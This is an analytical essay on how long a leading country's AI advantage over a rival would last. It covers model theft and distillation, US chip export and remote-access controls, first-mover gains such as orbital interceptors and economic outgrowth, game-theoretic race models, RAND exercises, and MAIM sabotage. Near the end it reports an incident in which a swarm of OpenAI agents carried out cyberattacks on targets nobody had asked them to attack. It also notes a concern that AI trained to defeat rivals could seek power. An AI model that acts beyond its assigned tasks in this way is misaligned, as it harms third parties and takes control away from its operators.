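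The rival can make up for some of this by concentrating on fewer jobs. If the leader uses 5 percent of its copies for military work and sells the use of the rest, while the rival uses half of its own for military work, each has 50,000 military copies. Amodei argued in 2025 that China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI than the United States, even if the two countries had equally good models. Ding doubts this and says China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people between its civilian and military industries.

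A more efficient model would also help the rival. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, which it released in November, has 750 billion parameters but matches the performance of models with two to three trillion. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips found a way to run an equally good model with a third of the computation, it could run three tenths as many copies as the leader. The rival would keep this benefit only until the leader adopted the same method.

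The shortage hurts the rival most in AI research, where lost progress accumulates. Suppose the leader improves its model at a steady pace and the rival does its own research from the day of the theft. Extra copies probably duplicate some of each other's work, so the pace of research might plausibly rise with the square root of the number of copies. With a tenth of the copies, the rival would then progress at 32 percent of the leader's pace. After a year it would reach the level the leader had reached after 3.8 months, so it would be 8.2 months behind again.

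| Rival's copies, as a share of the leader's | Lag after a year, square-root rule | Lag after a year, pace proportional to copies |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 10% | 8.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 4% | 9.6 months | 11.5 months |

These shares are loosely based on real estimates. China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, Sullivan said in October, but smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent (The Harvard Crimson reported both figures). Anthropic cites a study's estimate that if the United States tightens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which is close to the one-tenth case.

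Even on the worst assumption in the table, the rival is less than a year behind one year after the theft. The rival could also steal the next model, distil it or learn from published research. But if it depends on theft, its lag could start growing whenever the leader's companies improve their security.

### The new limits on remote access

According to Sullivan's figures, smuggling and remote access provide about 90% of China's effective chip supply. Until recently, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

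A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, counts for almost 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, while a leading developer uses many thousands.

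Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading work across sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

The same rule removes an export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. The controls therefore apply mainly to chips. They limit how many copies of a model a rival can run and how quickly it can train the next one, but they do not stop it from getting a copy.

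Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. If releases came a year apart and each new model were still two months behind on its release date, Moonshot's average lag would rise from five months to eight, and it would be 14 months behind just before each release. With fewer chips, Moonshot might also be further behind on release day. But other Chinese companies could release better models in between, and some data centres may get licences.

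Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new limits could delay it until early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the American government and American AI companies. These pressures reinforce each other, because a company needs a certain number of chips even to distil a model well.

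### Whether a lead of one or two years is worth having

Anthropic wants the United States to go further. Its May 2026 essay argues that Chinese developers have stayed close only by getting around chip controls and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both. China would not reach American companies' 2028 capabilities until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason for caution about its estimates, but its reasoning does not depend on who makes it.

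The essay predicts a continuing contest with no finish line, which makes the lead a gap advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing is much less frightening without a finish line such as a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because the losers may eventually catch up. Anthropic's answer is that the lead would reinforce itself, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better models, which then help build their successors. Self-improving technology of this kind produced most of the very large gaps in RAND's economic model.

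Ding thinks the essay rests on several assumptions that Anthropic has not justified, including one about timing. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and the new essay is about 2028. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a short lead matters less and the drawbacks of chip controls matter more. The controls could push China to develop its own advanced chips and lead chip suppliers to rearrange their business so that future American restrictions have less effect.

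The slipping date is a fair reason to distrust Anthropic's forecasts. But Ding wrote in May, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been. One reader commented on ChinAI that the critique barely considers the chance of massive improvement in a short time, and this seems right. Ding mentions recursive self-improvement as a reason AI could differ from earlier technologies, but then concentrates on how slowly organisations would adopt AI.

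Ding's strongest point is that AI adoption is slow. Anthropic claims that a government could field new military capabilities in weeks, citing a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the weapons development cycle has shrunk to weeks. Ding thinks the role of AI in the drones used there has been exaggerated. Ding also rejects the idea that China would adopt AI faster if its models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies.

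If adoption is slow, however, it is slow in both countries, and Anthropic is overestimating both what China would gain from an equal model and what the United States would gain from a two-year lead.

Ding is less convincing about distillation. Ding mostly questions whether Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated books, should be the one complaining. That does not show whether Chinese companies depend on distillation, and the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that at least one of them does, to some extent.

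A longer lead would make the biggest difference to projects of medium length. Suppose the leader needs 30 months to build a new weapon and one month to use it, and the rival needs 12 months to respond once it has equally good AI. If the rival's AI lags by 12 months, the leader has 24 months before the rival can respond, which is too short. If it lags by 24 months, the leader has 36 months and succeeds. The two ends of Anthropic's range could have very different military consequences for a project like this, but the difference between them would matter little for an attack that takes three weeks or a programme that takes ten years.

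### Which advantages an equal model removes

Once a rival has an equal model, the leader loses its monopoly on work that needs only a modest number of copies of the model. The rival can write the same exploits, look for hidden missile launchers in its own satellite images, and plan as far ahead as the leader. It can also test the model against its own defences to find out what the leader could have done to it. A tenth of the leader's chips may be enough for this work, though the rival still needs suitable data and time to prepare.

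The leader keeps the advantages that depend on how much work it can do. It can still check more software, test more weapon designs, do more AI research and serve more customers, whose payments buy more chips. Interconnects AI observes that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A leader with ten times the chips is well placed to keep making new tasks possible after its current model has leaked.

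These are still gap advantages, and they would disappear if the rival got as many chips. But building a chip plant takes years, so a lead in chips could last much longer than a lead in models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and only 2 percent in 2027. While the chip lead lasts, chip controls can slow a rival's research and the repair of its networks, but they offer little protection against a single well-chosen cyberattack by a rival that already has a good enough model.

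## Which first-mover gains survive the rival's arrival

A rival that develops an equal model still faces the effects of what the leader did in the months before. The rival may be able to reverse some of these effects within weeks but may never reverse others, yet people call them all first-mover advantage. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas point out in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners and even senior leaders often claim an advantage in moving first without defining "first mover".

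### What the rival has to undo

The undoing time is how long a rival needs, once it has equal AI, to get back to roughly where it would have been if the leader had never acted. The times in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has yet had to undo most of these gains.

| What the leader gained | Example | What the rival has to do | Undoing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A better weapon design | Rediscover it or steal it | Days to months |
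| Access | A hidden presence in a power company's network | Remove the intruder or replace the machines | Weeks to two years or more |
| Destruction of forces | The rival's missiles and submarines | Rebuild them | Months to years for truck-mounted launchers, about a decade for submarines |
| Positions | Interceptors in orbit above the rival's launch sites | Dislodge the leader | Weeks to years, or never |
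| Agreements | A treaty that limits the rival's arsenal | Withdraw, then rebuild what it gave up | About six months' notice, plus the rebuilding |

A lead in knowledge is usually the easiest for a rival to close, which is why Avi Parrack, in a piece for Forethought (2026), puts more weight on the American lead in computing power, about nine to one, than on the lead in AI research. But the leader keeps what it has learned about the rival, so if it has mapped the rival's command bunkers, the rival has to build new ones.

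Access is harder to judge because the rival may not know when it has finished removing the intruders. Even after a thorough search, its government might hesitate in a crisis because it fears that someone is still inside. The leader could benefit from that doubt after it had lost all its access. (Repairs to the leader's own software last longer, since a rival has no way to undo them.)

A rival that has lost its forces mainly needs some way to retaliate, so it doesn't have to replace exactly what it lost. A new missile submarine can take more than ten years, but launchers on trucks might restore the ability to retaliate much sooner. The rival's undoing time is therefore the time it needs to build the quickest adequate substitute, provided the leader does not strike again first.

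States can formally leave agreements quite easily. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and it left the following June. A rival that signed an agreement under threat could do the same as soon as the threat stopped working. But if it had scrapped half its missiles under the agreement, it would still have to rebuild them, and the leader would keep what its inspectors had learned.

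A leader can also use a gain that fades quickly to get one that lasts. Suppose the leader has access to the rival's command network for two months and uses that access to carry out a successful disarming strike. The rival would need three years to rebuild, but within that time the leader forces it to accept inspectors who prevent any rebuilding. If the rival gets equal AI six months after the leader, it can clean its networks, but that no longer helps it much. For this to work, the leader has to secure each new gain before the rival can undo the previous one.

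### Could a leader keep its rivals out of space?

A leader in space launch gets its advantage mainly from its rockets, so a rival cannot remove that advantage just by matching the leader's AI. In the Forethought podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could use its lead to "pull up the ladder" behind it. SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its very large Starship rocket is flying. David (2026), in *Space Launch*, reports that President Trump signed a policy in August that aims for more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

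In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate what that would take. They say industry on Earth will eventually reach limits, for instance because of the heat it gives off. In some orbits, a square metre receives five to seven times as much usable solar energy as one on the ground. A state that expanded into space and kept everyone else on Earth could therefore end up with nearly all the world's industry.

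The leader could do this peacefully, by filling the best orbits with data centres and claiming the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues call this soft lock-out, and they estimate that it would add $49 billion to $73 billion to the cost of a comparable presence in space, which is only 5 to 7 percent of a project costing about $1 trillion. A rival whose space budget doubled every year could afford the extra cost about five weeks later. So the leader might hold these positions permanently and gain very little from them.

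In hard lock-out, the leader uses orbiting interceptors to destroy rivals' rockets as they climb. The US Air Force began studying orbital interceptors for missile defence in 1961, according to Stein and colleagues, but launching enough of them was extremely demanding by the standards of the 1980s and early 1990s. Stone and colleagues estimate that, at today's launch and hardware prices, a system that could attempt hard lock-out would cost $150 billion to $390 billion. Over 20 years, the cost would be $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, or $30 billion to $80 billion a year. The United States is already pursuing a similar system for missile defence, Golden Dome, which one estimate puts at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

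Stopping rockets on their way to orbit is easier than stopping a nuclear attack. The rockets typically burn for eight minutes or more, compared with about three for a missile from a Chinese silo, so an interceptor has more time to reach them. The leader also doesn't have to stop every rocket. It would be a catastrophe if even a few nuclear warheads got through, but a rival that loses nine rockets out of ten pays ten times as much for each cargo that arrives, which might be enough to stop it from building an industry. However, if a single cargo of machines could make more machines from material on the Moon, the rival would need only one or two cargoes to arrive.

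Stone and colleagues consider how rivals could fight back by launching so many rockets at once that the interceptors cannot stop them all, destroying the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons, or threatening war on Earth. Parrack and Davidson also discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's launch sites. A rival can do most of these without having anything in orbit. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. Such a missile only has to reach the satellite's altitude, so it can burn for much less time than a rocket going into orbit, which would give the interceptors less chance to stop it.

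The cost estimate is based on today's fixed launch sites. A rival could launch from ships or build new sites, and the leader would then need interceptors in range of many more places.

If the rival destroys some of the interceptors, it has to send its own rockets through the gap before the leader fills it. A leader with 99 percent of the world's launch capacity could fill it very quickly. In *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue that the United States should prepare for a war of attrition in space instead of concentrating on a surprise first strike. They expect the advantage to go to the side whose industry can keep launching through a long fight. The leader would do well in such a war, but only while its launch sites survived and it kept building faster than its rivals.

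Hard lock-out would probably remain a gap advantage. The leader would cross a threshold when it first had enough interceptors to close the rival's launch sites, but would then have to pay for the system every year and keep it ahead of the rival's countermeasures. If the leader stopped replacing interceptors, and a fifth of them failed or fell out of orbit each year, about half would be gone after three years. A rival with equal AI could shorten that time by designing better lasers and anti-satellite missiles.

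A leader could try to block rivals' launches by filling orbits with debris, which nobody would have to maintain. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* finds that destroying large objects in orbit could raise the cost of launches and temporarily close some routes, but would be unlikely to stop rivals leaving Earth altogether. The debris would also destroy satellites, probably including the leader's own. The essay expresses somewhat more concern about a state that establishes a self-sustaining presence beyond Earth and then launches very large quantities of fine debris behind it.

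Stone and colleagues give a 10 percent chance that the balance of power in space just reflects the balance on Earth. They give an 85 percent chance that growth in space produces a large lead, with lock-out adding only a little to it, and that a well-resourced follower could still recover. They give the remaining 5 percent to hard lock-out producing a DSA, which would require the leader to hold off its rivals until its space industry dwarfed everything on Earth. These percentages are judgements, not calculations, but Stone and colleagues think lock-out will probably fail to produce a DSA even though they consider it the most concrete and concerning route to one in space.

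### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson describes a lead that a late rival might never close. The leading country would grow its economy until every other was negligible by comparison, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

For a long time, national economies have grown at roughly steady percentage rates, which leave their relative sizes unchanged. After AGI, a country could spend its output on AI and robots that produce more output, so larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. If an economy's growth rate were proportional to its size, and countries did not trade or copy each other, a country that started with 60 percent of world output would have 86 percent once its economy had grown tenfold, and 98 percent once it had grown a hundredfold. Davidson acknowledges that most economists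 do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that mark through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73 percent, close to the 70 percent Davidson suggests. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

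No country makes everything it needs, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate many industries, including the one that makes the chipmaking machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson considers a case in which every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take about 19 months if output doubled every year, and about 11 days if it doubled every week. A government might accept that temporary loss in exchange for permanent economic dominance, or threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms.

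Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. A country behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort. He finds it most plausible that the effort would come from a group of allies extending today's export controls against authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power in a coup.

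A comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that technology would spread much more slowly once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or "months maybe", and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is reasonable for secret methods, but it applies less to the robots themselves, since a buyer can take one apart.

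Davidson argues that the larger bloc pulls ahead because it is larger, even if everyone has the same AI. China could match the best American model six months late, or on the same day, and still fall steadily behind if it were outside a bloc that had most of the world's output and refused to share its technology. To keep up, China would have to find trading partners and copy the bloc's inventions. It would probably have years to try, with no sharp deadline.

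Even such a lead would be temporary if technology reached its limits and the others caught up. Davidson argues that the leader could keep its advantage by taking unclaimed resources while it was ahead, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If it then had 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it would stay dominant even after its rivals had the same technology.

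Whether a country could take more than its share is less clear. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an EA Forum post, thinks the first to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the sun, would have a high chance of gaining a DSA. Another asks whether anything about settling the solar system favours whoever goes first. Parrack and Davidson discuss some possible reasons in their podcast, including more chances to improve the machines and the use of material that nobody has to launch from Earth. If these are weak, a country with 60 percent of the world's output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, which would give it a permanent majority but leave it far from complete domination.

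Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world before a competitor catches up. Suppose the company is the only one with frontier AI and has a nine-month lead. It begins with $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's industrial capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end of the nine months. If it doubles once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it reaches only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI might already be far beyond AGI when the nine months began. But the government would also have to allow a private company to acquire more industry than the rest of the world combined.

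### Why a leader may not use its window

The leader must act to secure any of these gains, and it may not act in time. It can measure how good its own model is, but whether it has crossed a threshold also depends on the rival's defences, which are secret. A government might be able to find all of its rival's missile launchers in March and not realise it until July. The time it needs includes those four months as well as the time to build the weapons.

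Testing causes further delay. If each trial of a new method for finding submarines succeeds or fails independently, the leader needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. It might achieve this by secretly following submarines for a year or two, but by then a rival six months behind would have equally good AI. The leader still could not rehearse the actual attack.

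A leader that would rather threaten than attack has to convince its rival that the threat is real. If it proves that it can find the rival's launchers, the rival will move them. Interceptors in orbit make a better threat, because the rival can see them but has no quick way to protect its rockets. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* compares such systems to the fleets that dominant naval powers used to control trade routes and coerce weaker states.

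On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States has weapons in orbit. According to *Spacepower without ownership* (Moalem, 2026), this was the first time a Pentagon official had confirmed it publicly. Meink did not say what the weapons are or how they work. The announcement may deter an attack on American satellites without helping a rival design a countermeasure, but it is probably too vague to force a rival to give anything up.

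The leader may also have a lot to lose from a war in space. Novelly (2026) warns in *Space war looms* that such a war would cripple the global economy by disrupting the satellites that support financial transactions and navigation at sea, and would make it harder for the US military to carry out some of its main missions on Earth. A country with most of the world's satellites might therefore be reluctant to start shooting down rockets, even if it expected to win.

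Governments sometimes also decline to use an advantage on moral or political grounds. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability for space dominance but hold back from using it. Davidson doubts that Americans would support shutting other democracies out of trade to dominate them, since doing so would conflict with values such as freedom and justice and make Americans poorer. The United States gained no lasting control over the Soviet Union from its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. A leader in AI might behave differently, especially if a small group had taken power and had AI systems that obeyed every order. It would be as wrong for a rival to count on restraint as to assume that the leader will do everything it can.

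### Being able to win and having won

A state can have a DSA without ever using it, but it can win only while the advantage lasts. If the leader could have disarmed its rival in March but did nothing, the rival may have equal AI and hidden missiles by September. Its only loss is then that it was vulnerable for some months, perhaps without knowing it.

A leader has won only when it has made a change that its rival cannot reverse in time to matter. To judge how much the rival has lost, an analyst would therefore need to know how many of its missiles still work, who else has access to its networks, whether it can still reach orbit, and what agreements it has signed, as well as when it matched the leader's model.

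## How beliefs about thresholds shape racing and prevention

Governments act on what they believe a lead is worth, and they may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China can be relaxed about a one- or two-year American lead in AI because the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence or in AI that improves itself. If China's leaders came to think that the first superintelligence could disarm them, they would see the same lead as an emergency.

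### What the follower expects to keep

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two states that each decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. *V* is the value of AGI, and π is the probability that it is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. If it isn't, both states suffer damage *D*. The state that deploys first pays a cost *I*, and the follower keeps a share *S* of the value. Their expected payoffs are

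leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of going first:

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*.

*D* drops out because a misaligned AGI would harm both states equally, whichever one deployed it. Fear of a catastrophe therefore gives neither state a reason to let the other go first.

The table uses invented numbers: *V* is 100, π is 80 percent, *D* is 500 and *I* is 10.

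| Follower's share | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 10% | −38 | −92 | 54 |
| 25% | −50 | −80 | 30 |
| 40% | −62 | −68 | 6 |
| 50% | −70 | −60 | −10 |

Both states expect to lose in every row, so they would be better off if nobody deployed AGI. But if the follower keeps nothing, each would rather lose 30 than 100, and will deploy if it expects the other to. The paper calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With *S* at zero, the region runs from a *V* of 12.5 to 137.5. If *D* doubles to 1,000, the top rises to 262.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

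The advantage of going first shrinks as the follower's share rises, and in this example it disappears at about 44 percent. The paper puts the share near zero for AGI because it assumes the first state to have AGI would dominate the other in every field. It also treats the share as fixed, however far behind the follower is.

A simple extension can connect the two. Suppose the value of AGI arrives evenly over 20 years and the follower is six months behind. If the leader has only a gap advantage, it gets all of the value for six months and half of it after that. The follower gets 48.75 percent of the total, and going first is worth −8. If the leader instead uses the six months to disarm the follower permanently, the follower gets nothing and going first is worth 70. A leader with only a gap advantage would need a lead of more than two and a half years for going first to have a positive value.

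In the model, only the leader pays for AGI. If the follower also has to pay 10 for its own, going first is worth 2 when the advantage comes from the gap and 80 when it comes from crossing the threshold. So the gap may still give states a reason to hurry, but a much weaker one than the threshold does.

Governments will rarely be sure which kind of advantage they face. With the original costs, a government does better by going first if it thinks there is more than about a 10 percent chance that the leader will keep everything. A government that doubts AGI would give the leader a DSA, but doesn't rule it out, could therefore still want to race.

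A state may also race because it thinks its rival is careless. Suppose it believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and that its rival's AGI has a 75 percent chance. *D* then no longer cancels out, and going first is worth about 19 even if the advantage is only a six-month gap. Both states can believe this about each other, and each then wants to go first more strongly the more it fears a catastrophe.

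The paper's main remedy for the winner-takes-all incentive is a treaty that shares the gains from AGI. In this example, the treaty would have to give the follower about 48 percent of the gains to close the suicide region completely. The follower would also have to trust the leader to keep sharing them once the leader was strong enough to stop, and that is hardest to believe when the leader can disarm the follower.

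Monitoring can improve or worsen safety in the model. A leader that can see its rival is years away from AGI can take the time to make its system safe. But a follower that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

### Whether danger can restrain both sides

Shared danger can matter more if neither side has started racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, let two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. A careful country facing an accelerating one still has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

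(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The table shows one country's expected payoffs when *A* is 100, *x* is 30 percent and *c* is 10.

| What the second country gets (*B*) | Both careful | Accelerating alone | Careful alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 90 | 84 | 76 | 80 |

If the second country gets nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. If the second country gets 80, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each wants to be careful as long as the other is. With these numbers, a country should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to be careful.

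Once the rival has accelerated, both countries incur *c* whatever the other one does, so *c* no longer affects the decision, as in the pre-emption model. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether the rival might still hold back. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the race is already under way.

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same beliefs, which they acknowledge is a simplification. It matters because one government's belief in a threshold can be enough to make both race. Suppose one government thinks the country that finishes second gets nothing, while the other thinks it gets 80. The first government accelerates whatever its rival does. The other government would have preferred to be careful, but now that it faces an accelerating rival, it expects 76 if it is careful and 80 if it accelerates, so it accelerates too.

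Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also affect whether countries race. In a repeated version of the game, the countries keep the same strategy until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. With the payoffs in the first row of the table, careful development is stable only if it earns enough extra in each round to outweigh the temptation to accelerate. The extra has to be just over 0.5 if AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each round, and more than 10 if the chance is 50 percent. It is doubtful that careful developers earn more at all, since customers can switch to a better model very quickly.

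Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a more hopeful conclusion with a series of payoff tables. They start from the view of people who favour racing and change one payoff at a time.

| Version | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A DSA is less likely | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
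| Cooperation has extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the order of the rewards is supposed to matter, not their exact values. In the third version of the game, the paper lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, because even a state that gets AGI first may not be far enough ahead to dominate the others. The paper concludes that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in the strict sense. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a cautious government would still race. Holding back becomes the better reply to a restrained rival only in the fourth version, where cooperation brings its own benefits. Stronger doubts about a DSA could have had the same effect. If racing while the rival holds back were worth only 2, a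 state would want to hold back whenever it expected its rival to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a state's choice affects what its rival believes. A state that races may convince its rival that AGI gives a DSA and that nobody will agree to hold back. This argument is persuasive when neither government has made up its mind, but weaker when the rival is already committed.

### What participants did in RAND's exercises

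RAND has tested how people in government might respond to such a situation. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Participants play the officials, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend what the president should do.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. American intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

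Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants had to choose a response without knowing whether AGI would give a durable first-mover advantage, and they wanted the government to be able to find this out quickly.

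The exercises show a connection between belief and response, but not that one caused the other. Someone who already distrusts China, for example, may be more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour aggression. A better test would give some groups intelligence reports that China could recover the lost ground within months, and other groups reports that it could not.

The scenario may also have encouraged people to think in terms of thresholds, since it gives China a 12-month deadline and has the American company announce that it has crossed one. The participants represented only the American side, so the exercises offer little evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to the same news. RAND's Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness rather than prediction, and six runs are more useful for preparedness.

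### Sabotage as a reply to a feared threshold

A state that expects to lose a race could try to stop the leader instead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if any state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by firing missiles at its data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying.

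The proposal depends heavily on the kind of advantage states expect. In the 20-year example, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, a follower expects to get 40 if both states reach AGI together. A follower that arrives six months late gets 39 if the leader has only a gap advantage, and nothing if the leader crosses the threshold and disarms it first. Delaying the leader by six months is therefore worth 1 to the follower in the gap case and 40 in the threshold case. If attacking a data centre carried a risk of war equivalent to losing 10, the follower would have reason to attack only in the threshold case.

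If states believed that AI advantage came only from relative gaps, they might still sabotage each other's projects when doing so was easy and hard to trace. But a threat to bomb data centres over a temporary disadvantage would be hard to believe, and so unlikely to deter. The follower would also have to keep interfering, since the leader would pull ahead again after each repair.

A gap that widens by itself is a harder case. The follower could eventually lose a great deal, but it would have no fixed deadline for acting, and RAND's economic model suggests that one act of sabotage might delay the loss by little more than a year.

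Supporters of MAIM also fear superintelligence itself, which gives them a justification that doesn't depend on any state gaining an advantage. In the pre-emption example, a 20 percent chance of losing 500 is an average loss of 100 for each state, more than the follower could lose by coming second. A state that believed this would want to stop every project, including its own. It might prefer to do this by agreement, but if its rival refused, it would have a reason to sabotage the rival's project.

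Even a state that fears a threshold may have a better option than sabotage. If it thinks the leader is about to find its mobile missiles, it can move or hide them, which seems much less likely to start a war than attacking a data centre. But a government that believes superintelligence will be decisive, without knowing how, cannot prepare a specific defence, so attacking the AI project may look like its only choice. Vague claims about a DSA could therefore make MAIM seem more necessary than it is.

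Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see benefits in the proposal. A successful deterrence regime would slow everyone down, remove the reason to race, and leave more time for safety research and negotiation. But they doubt it could last. Although sabotage can disable a large data centre, algorithms and chips would keep improving until states could go beyond today's frontier without one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that AI projects will become very secure against hacking. States could then threaten them only with missiles, and might fire these because they wrongly believed that a data centre was training a superintelligence. MAIM works only if all the important governments already believe in it, and one that hadn't understood the danger might carry on until someone attacked. Another concern is that states would train AI to defeat their rivals, which could encourage the AI to seek power.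 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not decide whether MAIM would be more dangerous than a race, which also increases the risk of nuclear war.

The proposal seems weakest when the feared threshold is closest, because a rival might not notice new software until the leader was ready to act. A long construction programme would give the rival time to respond, but also time to use a safer countermeasure.

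### How far a leader can afford to slow down

The leader faces the opposite problem, because it may want to slow down for safety without losing its advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress has been much faster since about the summer. His second is a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

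His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has unilaterally committed to the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race.

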